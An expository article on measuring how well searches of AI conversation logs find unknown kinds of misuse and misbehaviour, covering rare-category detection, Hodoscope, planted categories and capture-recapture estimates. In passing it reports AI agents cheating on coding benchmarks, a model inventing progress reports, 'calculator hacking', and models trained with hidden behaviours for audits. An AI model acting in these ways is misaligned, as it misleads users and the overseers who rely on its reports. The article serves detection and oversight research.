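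If 1 in 150 conversations is misuse, as the example audit found, a provider would need to read about 2,100 random conversations to collect 14 cases. Those 14 would mostly come from common categories. The audit's 12 rarest categories account for 16 of its 2,000 cases, so there is an 11% chance that the 14 would include any case from those categories. To certify recall for the fake references category alone, the provider would need about 700,000 conversations. These rules can therefore show that a search has found most cases of misuse, but not that it has found most kinds.

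Researchers often leave out what readers need to judge the risk. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) argues that anyone who stops early in a rigorous review should be able to say how confident they are that they reached a given recall. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found no stated stopping rule in 57 of 96 reviews that excluded papers automatically.

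### Algorithms that look for rare categories

Random reading gives every conversation the same chance of being read, though some look more promising than others. Pelleg and Moore (2004), in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, describe an astronomer with a huge collection of sky images. Known theories explain 99.9% of the objects. Of the rest, 99% are odd for uninteresting reasons, such as a satellite crossing the picture, so only 1 object in 100,000 is worth studying. If software shows the astronomer the strangest images, nearly all will show satellites or camera faults.

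Pelleg and Moore therefore set a different task, which later researchers call rare-category detection. An algorithm picks a few records, an expert labels each one with a category, and the algorithm uses the labels to pick the next few. The expert can add, split or delete categories along the way. Pelleg and Moore measure success by the number of labels the expert must give before seeing at least one member of every category, assuming that one example is enough to recognise the rest of its category.

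Their best method, Interleave, starts by fitting a mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points. It then works as follows:

1. Assign each record to the cloud that most probably produced it.
2. Within each cloud, list the records that fit it worst.
3. Take the top record from each list in turn, with up to 20 times as many from a "background" list of records that fit no cloud.
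4. Have the expert label these records, refit the model with the labels, and repeat.

Step 2 matters because a large cloud makes the region around it seem well populated, so a small group nearby doesn't look unusual in the data as a whole. Judging each record only against its own cloud removes this effect of size.

In a catalogue of 1.4 million sky objects, the smallest of seven classes had 24 members. An expert using Interleave would have found one after labeling about 250 objects, compared with an average of about 58,000 in random order. But on a noisy dataset of shellfish (abalone) measurements, random order seemed to be the best strategy in the long run.

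He and Carbonell (2007), in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, look instead for places where the data suddenly become denser. Suppose a rare category is expected to have $K$ members. Their algorithm finds the smallest circle, centred on any record, that contains about $K$ records, and calls its radius $r'$. It then counts the records within $r'$ of every record $i$, which gives $n_i$, and scores each record by the largest drop in that count among its neighbours:

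$$s_i=\max_{j\ \text{within}\ t r'\ \text{of}\ i}(n_i-n_j).$$

The expert labels the record with the highest score. If that record does not belong to a new category, the algorithm increases $t$, which widens the neighbourhood, and tries again. When there are several rare categories, the algorithm repeats this search for each expected category size and skips records close to those the expert has already labelled.

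| Data | Density method | Interleave | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rare points among 1,000 ordinary ones | 3 | 35 | 101 |
| Abalone, 20 classes | 125 | 280 | 483 |
| Space shuttle data, 7 classes | 87 | 140 | 512 |
| Four small groups inside a large X-shaped one | 5 | 1,190 | 83 |

Each figure is the number of labels needed to find at least one example of every class. In the last row, Interleave needed far more labels than random order, probably because its model treated some of the small groups as part of the large one.

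He and Carbonell's method works when a rare category forms a tight group and the ordinary data around it thins out gradually. Misuse may not meet either condition. The six fake references in the audit, for instance, may be scattered among ordinary requests for references. The tests used at most 33 measurements per record, while the vector for a short piece of text can have thousands, so success on shuttle data is only weak evidence that the method would work on conversations.

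The method also requires the number of categories and each one's share of the data as inputs. Errors of up to 20% in the shares did little harm, but an auditor looking for unknown misuse has no figures to enter. The auditor can work around this by running the search several times with different expected sizes, such as 5, 20 and 100. Later researchers also developed versions that do not need the shares. But even if the search needs fewer labels, the auditor cannot tell when the expert has seen every category without knowing how many there are.

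### Comparing groups with Hodoscope

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of agents and directs people to behaviours found in one group but not another, to help them find misbehaviour that nobody has defined. The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 classified as routine an action in which a coding agent looked up an answer it was supposed to work out. The model recognised the problem only after the researchers described the exploit to it.

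Hodoscope splits each agent's log into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, what the agent did and why, and leaves out names specific to the project. A method called t-SNE then places the summaries' vectors on a flat map with similar actions close together. The software then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. For $K$ groups, the density difference for group $g$ at point $p$ is

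$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat f_g(p)$ is the estimated density of group $g$ at that point. A high value means that the group acts in this way more than the others do on average. Reviewers can look at the map, where such areas appear in red, or read the actions in a suggested order. To choose the next action, Hodoscope multiplies a weight based on the density difference by the distance to the nearest action already chosen. The second factor stops it from showing the same behaviour over and over.

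Zhong and colleagues tried this on three sets of logs from coding agents, with about 63,700 actions in total:

- On Commit0, a test of writing software from scratch, they compared 15 models. Hodoscope led them to a flaw nobody had reported, which let agents copy solutions that the test should have hidden. After the organisers fixed it, the scores of five models fell by between 12 and 31 percentage points.
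- On ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by cheating, they compared GPT-5's behaviour on impossible tasks with its behaviour on the original ones. They found several known kinds of cheating again.
- On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, they compared one model with four others and rediscovered a known flaw similar to the one in Commit0.

None of these reviews took more than ten minutes or required reading more than 12 actions. To measure how much reading this saved, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules for what counted as confirmed misbehaviour and recorded how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first case. The table gives averages over ten runs.

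| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group's actions that were misbehaviour | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN clustering | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached the first case 6 to 23 times sooner than random order did. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the misbehaviour was rarest. On the other two, starting with the densest parts of the group's own map worked almost as well.

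Clustering did worse than random order on SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best setting for it. They ran HDBSCAN on the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. This put one-off oddities at the top along with the misbehaviour. Hodoscope ranks an action highly only if the target group does it often and the other groups do not.

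That also limits what Hodoscope can find. If every group misbehaves equally often, the density difference is close to zero and the behaviour does not stand out. For example, a provider that compared April with May could find a fraud that started in May, but not one that was equally common in both months. The provider could also compare countries, products or model versions. Each comparison might reveal something the others miss, but it would also produce harmless differences that someone has to read. On ImpossibleBench, only about one of Hodoscope's first 20 suggestions was confirmed misbehaviour.

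Zhong and colleagues also warn that a behaviour found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. The rarest behaviour in their tests made up 1.1% of the group's actions, whereas fake references make up 0.002% of the example audit's conversations. Their results are good evidence that comparing groups quickly exposes a fairly common exploit, but they do not show that it would find one several hundred times rarer.

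Examples found by such a search can improve detection, but they can also make it worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope to the instructions of models that look for cheating. At a 5% false alarm rate, the share of cases caught rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini. They suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular kinds of cheating. A provider that adds new categories to a filter's prompt should therefore check that the filter hasn't become worse at detecting others.

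### OpenAI's searches for high-value conversations

OpenAI also samples selectively. Its LASER method ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively") combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out "high-value data for evaluation". In its short description, OpenAI does not specify whether this data consists of more cases of known categories or cases of unknown ones.

The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model labels some conversations, a simple classifier trained on their vectors finds similar ones, and the reasoning model labels those next. This classifier needs examples of its target, so it is better suited to finding more of something already described. With a target as broad as "anything unsafe", the loop could find unfamiliar kinds of harm, but mainly those that resemble the first examples.

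An earlier OpenAI project, described in Sheahan (2026), *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, explicitly looks for unknown failures. The project uses reasoning models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user becomes more upset or frustrated, judge whether ChatGPT caused it, explain what went wrong, and cluster the explanations. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The method found specific failures, such as promising to work in the background and inventing progress reports. It also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

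A signal that doubles the rate of violations only halves the reading needed to find each one. User distress also works poorly as a signal of misuse, since someone who gets a convincing fake reference has no reason to be upset. In one of Sheahan's examples, which he calls a "fortunate catch", the models flagged a likely romance scam because the messages the user was writing to the victim sounded distressed.

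### Why targeted finds do not belong in the estimates

The misuse rate in a targeted search is not a reliable estimate of the rate across all the leftovers, because the search picks conversations that look more suspicious than the rest. Suppose a targeted search leads reviewers to 500 conversations, and 20 of them are misuse. Applying that 4% rate to all the leftovers would give about 12,000 missed cases, but the random check put the upper limit at about 300.

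The formulas for detectable prevalence and missing mass assume that every conversation had the same chance of selection. Stratified sampling can use unequal chances because the provider sets them and can correct for them. In a ranked search, a conversation's rank depends on the ranking method and on what reviewers have already seen, and most conversations have no chance of selection.

Singleton counts are especially misleading, because both Hodoscope and the algorithm by He and Carbonell avoid records similar to those already seen. Suppose the provider searches this way through the rest of the month's traffic, outside its original sample, and finds three new categories, each with one case. Adding them to the audit would give 43 categories, 11 of them singletons. The Chao1 estimate of unseen categories would rise from 8 to 15, even though the search had just found three of them.

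Callaghan and Müller-Hansen treated ranked papers as if they were a random sample in one version of their rule, and it missed the recall target in fewer than 1% of runs. They explain that this is cautious as long as the papers the software picks are at least as likely to be relevant as papers picked at random. That assumption is reasonable when the software has learned what reviewers want. But a model that has learned to find known misuse may rank an unfamiliar kind below ordinary conversations, and a long run of harmless results would then make an incomplete search look complete.

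Targeted searches can still improve the codebook. If a search turns up fake references, the provider can write a definition and have a model look for them in all 300,000 sampled conversations. If the model finds all six cases, the provider can soundly estimate their prevalence at about 1 in 50,000. Finding them does not correct the estimate of unseen categories, because the leftovers may contain other categories whose conversations the search ranked too low for anyone to read. The provider should therefore record how reviewers came to read each conversation, and draw the random sample for checking before the targeted search begins.

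## Testing the search with categories known to be there

Category recall, the share of the categories in the data that a search reports, is hard to measure because nobody knows how many categories the data contain. A provider can still measure recall for categories it already knows. It can insert conversations that belong to a known category (a planted category), or leave real conversations in the data and remove their category from the codebook and the prompts (a held-out category). The provider then checks whether the search reports the category as new.

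With planting, the provider chooses how rare each category is, but someone has to write or collect the conversations. A held-out category already has real conversations. Known categories tend to be common, but the provider can make one rarer by deleting all but a few of its cases at random.

### How to run the test

The provider should fix the design before anyone runs the search:

1. Choose types of misuse that differ in subject and in how closely they resemble ordinary requests.
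2. Write or select realistic cases of each type.
3. Give different types different numbers of cases, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.
4. Insert the raw conversations before the filter, so that every stage has a chance to lose them.
5. Have staff who don't know what was planted run the whole pipeline, including the human review.
6. Decide which planted types the search found, using a rule written in advance.
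7. Plot the share found against the number of cases.

Realistic examples of misuse are hard to write, partly because language models often refuse to produce them. Tamkin and colleagues used a version of Claude trained only to be helpful for their synthetic test of Clio. They still thought the model's evasiveness had lowered the quality of the harmful conversations. Artificial cases can also be easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked a model whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. If planted conversations stand out that much, the pipeline may group them by style and appear to have discovered the planted category.

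A provider can test whether a model can tell planted conversations from real ones by showing it one of each and asking which is real. Williams and colleagues did this with simulated coding sessions. Their model mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% after they improved the simulator, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

To test a search for misbehaviour by the model itself, the provider needs transcripts in which a model misbehaves in a known way. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses just a prompt, which tells the model to answer like someone with a particular trait and not to mention the instruction. The researchers then check whether their pipeline recovers the trait. *AuditBench* (2026) instead trains models to have hidden behaviours, using 40,000 synthetic documents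 for each. A classifier then scores the model's replies from 1 to 10 for how strongly they show the behaviour. Without such a check, a provider could blame the search for missing a behaviour that the model hardly ever showed.

In the invented example audit, the provider could plant 20 types over five runs. In each run, four types would have 1 case each, four would have 3, four would have 10, four would have 30 and four would have 100. The counts would rotate between runs so that every type is tested once at each count. This would add 576 conversations to each run, only 0.2% of the sample, but it could increase the 2,000 flagged conversations by more than a quarter. More runs with fewer planted cases in each would disturb the data less. The provider must also remove the planted conversations before estimating prevalence or unseen categories.

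Planted conversations have known labels, so the provider can follow them through the pipeline. If the filter flagged all six cases of a type but clustering then put them in different clusters, the provider knows to fix the clustering stage.

### Planted faults in image classifiers

Researchers had already used this kind of test on methods that look for blind spots, which are groups of similar images that a classifier gets wrong. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier researchers knew only some of a classifier's blind spots, so they could not properly measure what a method missed. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues created SpotCheck, a benchmark of simple pictures of coloured shapes, and trained classifiers to detect whether a picture contained a square. To create a blind spot, they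 mislabelled every training picture of one kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. They then confirmed that each classifier was about 99% accurate outside its blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

Their rule for a match has two parts. A reported group $\hat\Psi_k$ belongs to a true blind spot $\Psi_m$ if at least 80% of its images come from that blind spot:

$$\frac{|\hat\Psi_k\cap\Psi_m|}{|\hat\Psi_k|}\ge 0.8.$$

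The method has found the blind spot if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images.

If the example audit's pipeline puts six fake references in a cluster with 94 ordinary letters, this counts as a miss because only 6% of the cluster is fake references, even though it contains every case. If the pipeline instead reports four fake letters from employers and two from landlords as separate categories, it has found the type. A provider could relax the second part of the rule, because one clearly described case is enough to write a definition and search for the rest. The provider should also have two people who see only the reported definition decide whether it describes the planted misuse or is too broad, as "document fraud" would be.

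Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on the drawn shapes and then on photographs. For the photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Every method did much worse on photographs, even with the easier rule, and Plumb and colleagues warn against using scores on the shapes to predict performance on realistic images. Planting blind spots was also less reliable. The classifiers learned all the intended ones in only 65 of 90 set-ups, and the researchers excluded the rest.

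Each classifier had one to three blind spots, and every method found a smaller share of them when there were more to find. Many of the failures happened because a method merged several blind spots into one group. On photographs, all four methods were worse at finding blind spots that were more specific and therefore rarer. The same was true on the shapes for every method except Spotlight. A provider that plants one common category at a time will probably overestimate the recall of its search.

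Plumb and colleagues reserved 20 set-ups for choosing each method's settings. A provider should likewise keep the types it uses to improve its prompts separate from the types it uses to measure recall. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) later recreated SpotCheck to compare a new method with PlaneSpot, which was possible because the benchmark included a complete list of answers.

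A complete list also makes it possible to count false discoveries. For PlaneSpot, 2% of the reported groups matched no blind spot. In the photographs, as in real traffic, a group that matches nothing planted could be a genuine discovery, so there is no equivalent figure.

### How many categories a test needs

If the search finds 17 of 20 planted types, its estimated recall is 85%, but the sample is small, so the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval is wide, at roughly 62% to 97%. Even finding all 20 would only show, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 86%.

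If true recall is $R$, the chance of finding all $n$ planted types is $R^n$. To claim a recall of at least $R$ with 95% confidence, the provider needs enough types to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}.$$

For $R=95\%$, this gives 59 types, all found. A test that allows for a miss or two has to be larger.

| Recall to show | Types needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
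|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

As with checks of the leftovers, the provider must choose the size in advance and not add more types after a miss.

These numbers are counts of types, so extra conversations of the same type do not help. They also hold only if the types are independent. If 40 of the 59 are kinds of document fraud, one weakness in the summariser could hide most of them, and finding all 59 would be weak evidence that the search can find harassment or malware. The result applies only to the number of cases planted per type, so finding 59 types with 100 cases each is no evidence that the search can find a type with six.

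### Using measured recall in the detectable prevalence

The earlier calculations, including OpenAI's bound on new types, assumed that a pipeline always finds a category once it has enough cases, such as ten. A recall curve can replace this assumption. Let $r(k)$ be the measured recall for categories with $k$ cases in the sample. The chance of finding a category with prevalence $p$ is then

$$P(\text{found})=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}\,r(k).$$

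Each term is the chance that the sample contains exactly $k$ cases, multiplied by the chance that the search finds a category with $k$ cases. If $r(k)$ is zero for fewer than ten cases and one for ten or more, the formula gives the same answer as before.

Suppose the example audit's planted test produced these results:

| Cases per type | Types found, out of 20 | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
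| 1 | 2 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 3 | 6 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| 10 | 13 | 65% | 41% to 85% |
| 30 | 17 | 85% | 62% to 97% |
| 100 | 19 | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |

For numbers in between, the provider can use the recall at the next lower number tested, which is cautious if recall rises with the number of cases. The chances of finding a category in 300,000 conversations then become:

| Prevalence | Average cases | If ten cases are always enough | With measured recall |
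|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 6 | 8% | 32% |
| 1 in 19,000 | 15.8 | 95% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 60 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 150 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The old assumption underestimated the chance of finding the rarest categories, because the pipeline sometimes recognises a category from only a few cases, but it greatly overestimated the chance of finding the others. The lowest prevalence the audit can detect with 95% probability rises from 1 in 19,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

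Even that figure is right only if the measured recall is exact. The lower limit for recall at 100 cases is 75%, so the test can't support a 95% claim at any prevalence. The provider could say that it had about an 85% chance of finding a category with a prevalence of 1 in 5,000, and that the true chance could be as low as 62%.

OpenAI would need a large test to replace its assumption with evidence. In its calculation, OpenAI accepts a 0.5% chance that any given new type appears fewer than ten times. To show that the audit misses no more than 0.5% of types with ten cases, OpenAI would have to plant about 600 such types, with ten cases each, and find every type.

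### Clio's synthetic conversations

Clio's 94% score comes from a test with known topics, but it does not measure category recall. Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide them into narrower ones and write conversations for each, producing 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the topics. The researchers then gave it the 20 broad topics and had it assign each cluster to the best match. This gave 94% of conversations the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing.

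Clio therefore did not have to discover that any of the 20 topics existed. The topics were also large, averaging about 970 conversations each. Because the score counts conversations, losing a rare category would barely change it. If one topic had contained only six conversations and Clio had misplaced them all, accuracy would have fallen by 0.03 percentage points.

Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a similar set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the lower quality of the conversations and partly to overlap between topics such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

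They also ran Clio without giving it the topics, which is closer to a discovery test, but they judged the results by inspection. Most of the categories were sensible. However, Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a category about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. An analyst who saw only that category's title would not know that the data contained a group of questions about geopolitics.

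### Hiding the labels of an existing collection

Public collections that people have already labelled can serve as held-out tests. Löwe and Silcock (2026) tested a system on seven of them in *Agentic Clustering*. In their system, several language-model agents read samples and propose categories, another agent merges the proposals, and an auditor tries to place unseen texts in the resulting list.

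One collection has 3,080 questions from a bank's customers, which fall into 77 kinds. The system's first list had no category for the 40 questions about changing a working PIN. The auditor could place such questions only in neighbouring categories, with low confidence. That led another agent to search for more of them, and the system added the category. The new category ended up with 34 of the 40 questions and no others.

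The system lost two smaller categories in a collection of 4,156 question titles from 121 online forums. It first proposed separate categories for two blockchain platforms, EOSIO and Tezos, whose forums had 19 and 15 titles. Each category received only one to four texts in the audits, so the system merged them with a larger category for Ethereum. Löwe and Silcock say that it wrongly treated the small number of texts as evidence that the categories weren't real. The error was partly due to the texts themselves, since fewer than half of those titles named their platform.

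These are only two examples, chosen by the researchers as illustrations, but they show why a test should include categories of different sizes. In the forum test, the system produced 117 categories for the 121 forums when it was told roughly how many to expect. Without that range it produced 35, so at least 86 forums had no category of their own. Someone auditing real traffic has no such range to provide. Even the 117 categories were less accurate than their number suggests, because only 61% of titles were in the category that best matched their forum.

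The answer key can be incomplete too. Another collection includes 1,000 questions that its makers labelled as outside all 150 of their categories. In one run, the system divided many of these into coherent groups, such as trivia and household advice, and its score fell. A discovery search should find such groups, so reviewers should read any categories that match nothing in the answer key before counting them as errors.

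### LOGOS and the MAST list

An expert list of failures can also be used to check what a search finds. In *LOGOS*, Pi, Yang and Nguyen (2025) describe a system that writes a codebook from raw text, and they compare its output with MAST, an expert list of agent failures. The system produced 286 codes from logs of failed agent runs, and a model condensed them into 30 clusters. A model then matched the clusters to the MAST list, and the researchers checked the matches.

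The best version matched 88.2% of the expert codes, and the average across versions was 80.4%. The expert list in this comparison had 17 entries, apparently the 14 kinds of failure plus their three broad headings, so the best version matched 15 of 17. The exact interval is about 64% to 99%, which doesn't account for choosing the best version after seeing the results. The headings were easy to match, and each corresponded to four or five clusters. Without them, the score would be 12 out of 14.

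Two of MAST's failures have no assigned cluster. In a conversation reset, the agents' dialogue restarts and loses its progress. In information withholding, an agent fails to pass on something another agent needs. Withholding may be hard for any summariser to notice, because the log contains no step where it happens. LOGOS also merges or drops codes that appear fewer than six times, which could remove a rare failure before the comparison. Two other entries in the published mapping have labels that seem to come from a dataset about start-up pitches, so readers can confirm matches for only ten of the 14 kinds of failure.

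The matching rule was lenient, because an expert code counted as found if even one cluster was related to it. In another of the team's comparisons, on videos about programming with AI, eight broad clusters matched all nine expert codes, and one code matched seven of the eight clusters. Clusters that broad would match almost any list on the subject. Pi and colleagues defend counting only the expert codes the system missed, since unmatched clusters may be new insights. In the MAST comparison, eight clusters matched nothing, including one on mishandled login credentials. But if extra clusters carry no penalty, a longer list has more chances to match the expert codes.

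An expert list measures recall only if its categories occur in the data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* compares harms found in Reddit posts with the MIT AI Risk taxonomy, which experts compiled. If nobody on Reddit has described a particular risk in the taxonomy, the search did not fail by leaving it out.

### The calculator hacking backtest

A historical backtest runs a search on old data to see whether it finds something that people learned about later. OpenAI ran one in which its audit found calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web.

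The test is better evidence than a synthetic topic in one respect, because nobody invented the behaviour for the test. But it is one success in one attempt, so the exact 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 2.5% to 100%. The behaviour was also fairly common, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. It occurred in 11 of every 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2's production traffic, so a sample of 200,000 would contain about 22 cases, roughly twice the number at which OpenAI assumes perfect recall.

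OpenAI had little choice of behaviour to test with, since this was the only significant new misalignment it knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series. It could get more data by holding out the 20 categories it already tracks. At the measured rates, its 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations contain about 15 cases in which the model says it is being tested and about 2,250 in which it presents made-up facts as true. The other categories fall between these, so the results would roughly show how recall varies with frequency. But many of the 20 are well-known faults of language models, and an auditing model may recognise them even when they are left off its list.

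### Categories that nobody imagined

The main objection to all these tests is that somebody was able to imagine each planted category, while the search is meant to find categories nobody has imagined, which may be harder to find. The person who writes a planted case knows what makes it misuse and tends to make that clear, while a real user may hide it or mention it only in passing. The language model that does the searching was probably also trained on descriptions of the same frauds and attacks that the person planting them had read about. Plumb and colleagues likewise say it is an open question whether the blind spots they created differ from natural ones.

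Recall on planted categories is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. A search that misses a third of the types its own staff thought of has a problem whatever else is in the data, but one that finds them all could still have much lower recall for types the staff didn't think of. Planted categories can also make recall look too low, because badly written cases can be harder to recognise than real ones.

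Outsiders such as fraud investigators, letting agents or staff at another company can write some of the types, because they know about different kinds of misuse. They should work without seeing the codebook or prompts. They still have to imagine their types, but they are less likely to share the assumptions built into the pipeline. If the search finds 18 of 20 types written by the provider's own staff but only 11 of 20 written by outsiders, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, and the provider should use the lower figure in its calculations.

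Historical backtests use categories that have already been discovered, so nobody has to invent them. A provider should use the codebook and prompts from before the discovery, and preferably a model whose training data ended before anyone described the behaviour publicly, because a later model may recognise it from published reports. Backtests include only behaviours that somebody eventually noticed, which are likely to be more common or more conspicuous than those that remain unknown.

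Later incidents can add real cases to the recall curve. Suppose that a month after the example audit, some letting agents report fake references. The provider writes a definition, searches its old sample and finds six cases that the audit never reported, so it records a miss for a category with six cases. When the audit did report the category, the provider should still count the cases and record a success, or the record will consist only of failures. If the old sample contains no cases, the incident can't be used to measure recall, because there was nothing to find. Few incidents in a year will be both new and present in an old sample, so a provider will need planted categories for most of the curve.

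## Comparing independent searches and incident reports

A provider can also run a second, separate search and compare its categories with those of the first. The larger the share of categories that both searches find, the fewer there probably are left to find. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way, with a method called capture-recapture. They catch, tag and release some animals, and later catch another group. If every animal has the same chance of capture, the tagged share of the second group should roughly equal the share of the whole population that they caught the first time. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used the method to estimate how many faults a program contains and how many articles exist on a topic.

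### Estimating what two searches both missed

Suppose pipeline A is the one in the invented example audit, which found 40 categories. The provider then runs a different pipeline, B, on the same 300,000 conversations, and B finds 35. Reviewers compare the lists and find 30 categories in common, so the provider now knows of 45. B found 30 of A's 40 categories, or 75%. If B finds 75% of all categories, its 35 must be 75% of the total:

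$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}=\frac{40\times35}{30}\approx 47.$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of categories that each pipeline found, and $m$ is the number they share. A variant by Chapman, which corrects for small counts, also gives about 47:

$$\hat N=\frac{(n_A+1)(n_B+1)}{m+1}-1=46.6.$$

Together, the two pipelines therefore missed about two categories, and the upper limit of the usual approximate 95% interval for the total is about 50.

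This figure is close to the Chao1 estimate of 48 only by coincidence. Chao1 estimates how many categories had no case in the sample, while comparing A with B estimates how many had cases in the sample that both pipelines lost.

The estimate also depends on how reviewers match the lists. With 27 matches instead of 30, it would be 52, and with 33 it would be 42. Reviewers should therefore use the codebook's rules to settle the matches before anyone calculates the estimate.

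False categories raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, shows that when one list is complete and correct and the other contains errors, the estimate equals the true total divided by the second list's precision, the share of its entries that are real. If A's 40 categories were all that existed and five of B's 35 were mistakes, the formula would give about 47.

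### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that B is no more likely to find a category that A found than one that A missed. Two pipelines that share a component usually break this assumption. Suppose the sample contains 60 categories, but both pipelines use summaries that hide 13 of them. If A finds a share $a$ of the other 47 and B independently finds a share $b$, the estimate is

$$\frac{47a\times47b}{47ab}=47.$$

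The 13 hidden categories do not affect the result at all.

The estimate can be far too low even if the pipelines have nothing in common, because some categories are hard for any pipeline to find. Suppose 30 of the 60 categories are easy, and each pipeline has a 95% chance of finding any one of them. The other 30 are hard, and the chance is 20%. On average, each pipeline would find about 34 or 35 categories, and they would share 28. The provider would know of 41 categories and estimate a total of 42, so it would think it had missed one when it had missed 19.

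Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured the effect of a shared failure. Theodoro replayed AI agents' recorded sessions while two logs tracked their actions, and cut off both logs at the same moment. An average of 56 of the 332 actions in each run were missing from both logs, but capture-recapture accounted for only about two of them. Its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro compared the logs with a record of what the agents had changed, the interval from the same kind of estimate contained the true number in 250 of the 277.

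A provider can include dependence in the calculation. Let $\theta$ be the odds that B finds a category that A found, divided by the odds that B finds one that A missed. A alone found ten categories and B alone found five, so the number that both missed is

$$\theta\times\frac{10\times5}{30}.$$

If $\theta$ is 1, the searches are independent and there are about two categories that neither found. If $\theta$ is 10, there are about 17 that neither found, and the total is 62. The two lists cannot show which value is right.

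The provider can estimate $\theta$ from planted categories because it knows how many of them both pipelines missed. Suppose it plants 60 categories. Both pipelines find 36, only A finds 7, only B finds 5, and neither finds 12. The estimate of $\theta$ is then $(36\times12)/(7\times5)$, or about 12, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 46. Even if the planted categories resemble real ones, this interval means that both pipelines could have missed anywhere from about 5 to 77 real categories.

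### Choosing searches that differ

Rerunning the same pipeline with a new random seed mainly shows how stable it is. A second search is more informative if it changes the stage where the first is most likely to lose categories.

| What both searches share | What both will miss | A more useful second search |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Categories with no case in it | Draws new conversations |
| Filter | Misuse the filter does not recognise | Reads unflagged conversations |
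| Summaries | Misuse whose telling detail they omit | Reads the original text |
| Base model | Misuse the model considers ordinary | Uses human readers or fixed rules |
| Type of evidence | Misuse that looks harmless in the conversation | Uses complaints or incident reports |

Switching to another company's model may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer. This happened more when the models shared a developer or architecture, but also when both were accurate. Two leading models from rival companies may therefore miss many of the same categories. Similarly, models from different companies agreed about as closely on a shared codebook as models from the same company did.

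Changing the search method can make more difference to what is found. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared language models with Snyk's own rule-based scanner, which looks for security flaws in code. Of 17 kinds of flaw that the scanner had reported, Claude Opus 4.6 found every case of ten kinds and no cases of four others. The scanner's findings served as the answer key, so the comparison can't show which flaws the scanner missed.

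Searches that specialise in different subjects together find more categories, but they can make the estimated total too high. Suppose there are 20 kinds of fraud and 20 kinds of malware. Search A finds all the fraud and two kinds of malware, while search B finds all the malware and two kinds of fraud. They share four categories, so the formula gives $22\times22/4=121$ when there are only 40. Applying the formula to fraud and malware separately gives the correct total of 20 for each.

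### The main incident collections

Incident reports can serve as a search that differs almost entirely from the provider's own. They usually start with a victim, a journalist or a researcher, and collecting them doesn't require anyone to read private conversations.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from anyone, and editors review them. The project acknowledges that no single database can index every AI incident. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined it in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its submissions, and most of those who described their methods submit articles they happen to come across. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), AIAAIC, a collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, also accepts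 reports from anyone and reviews them.

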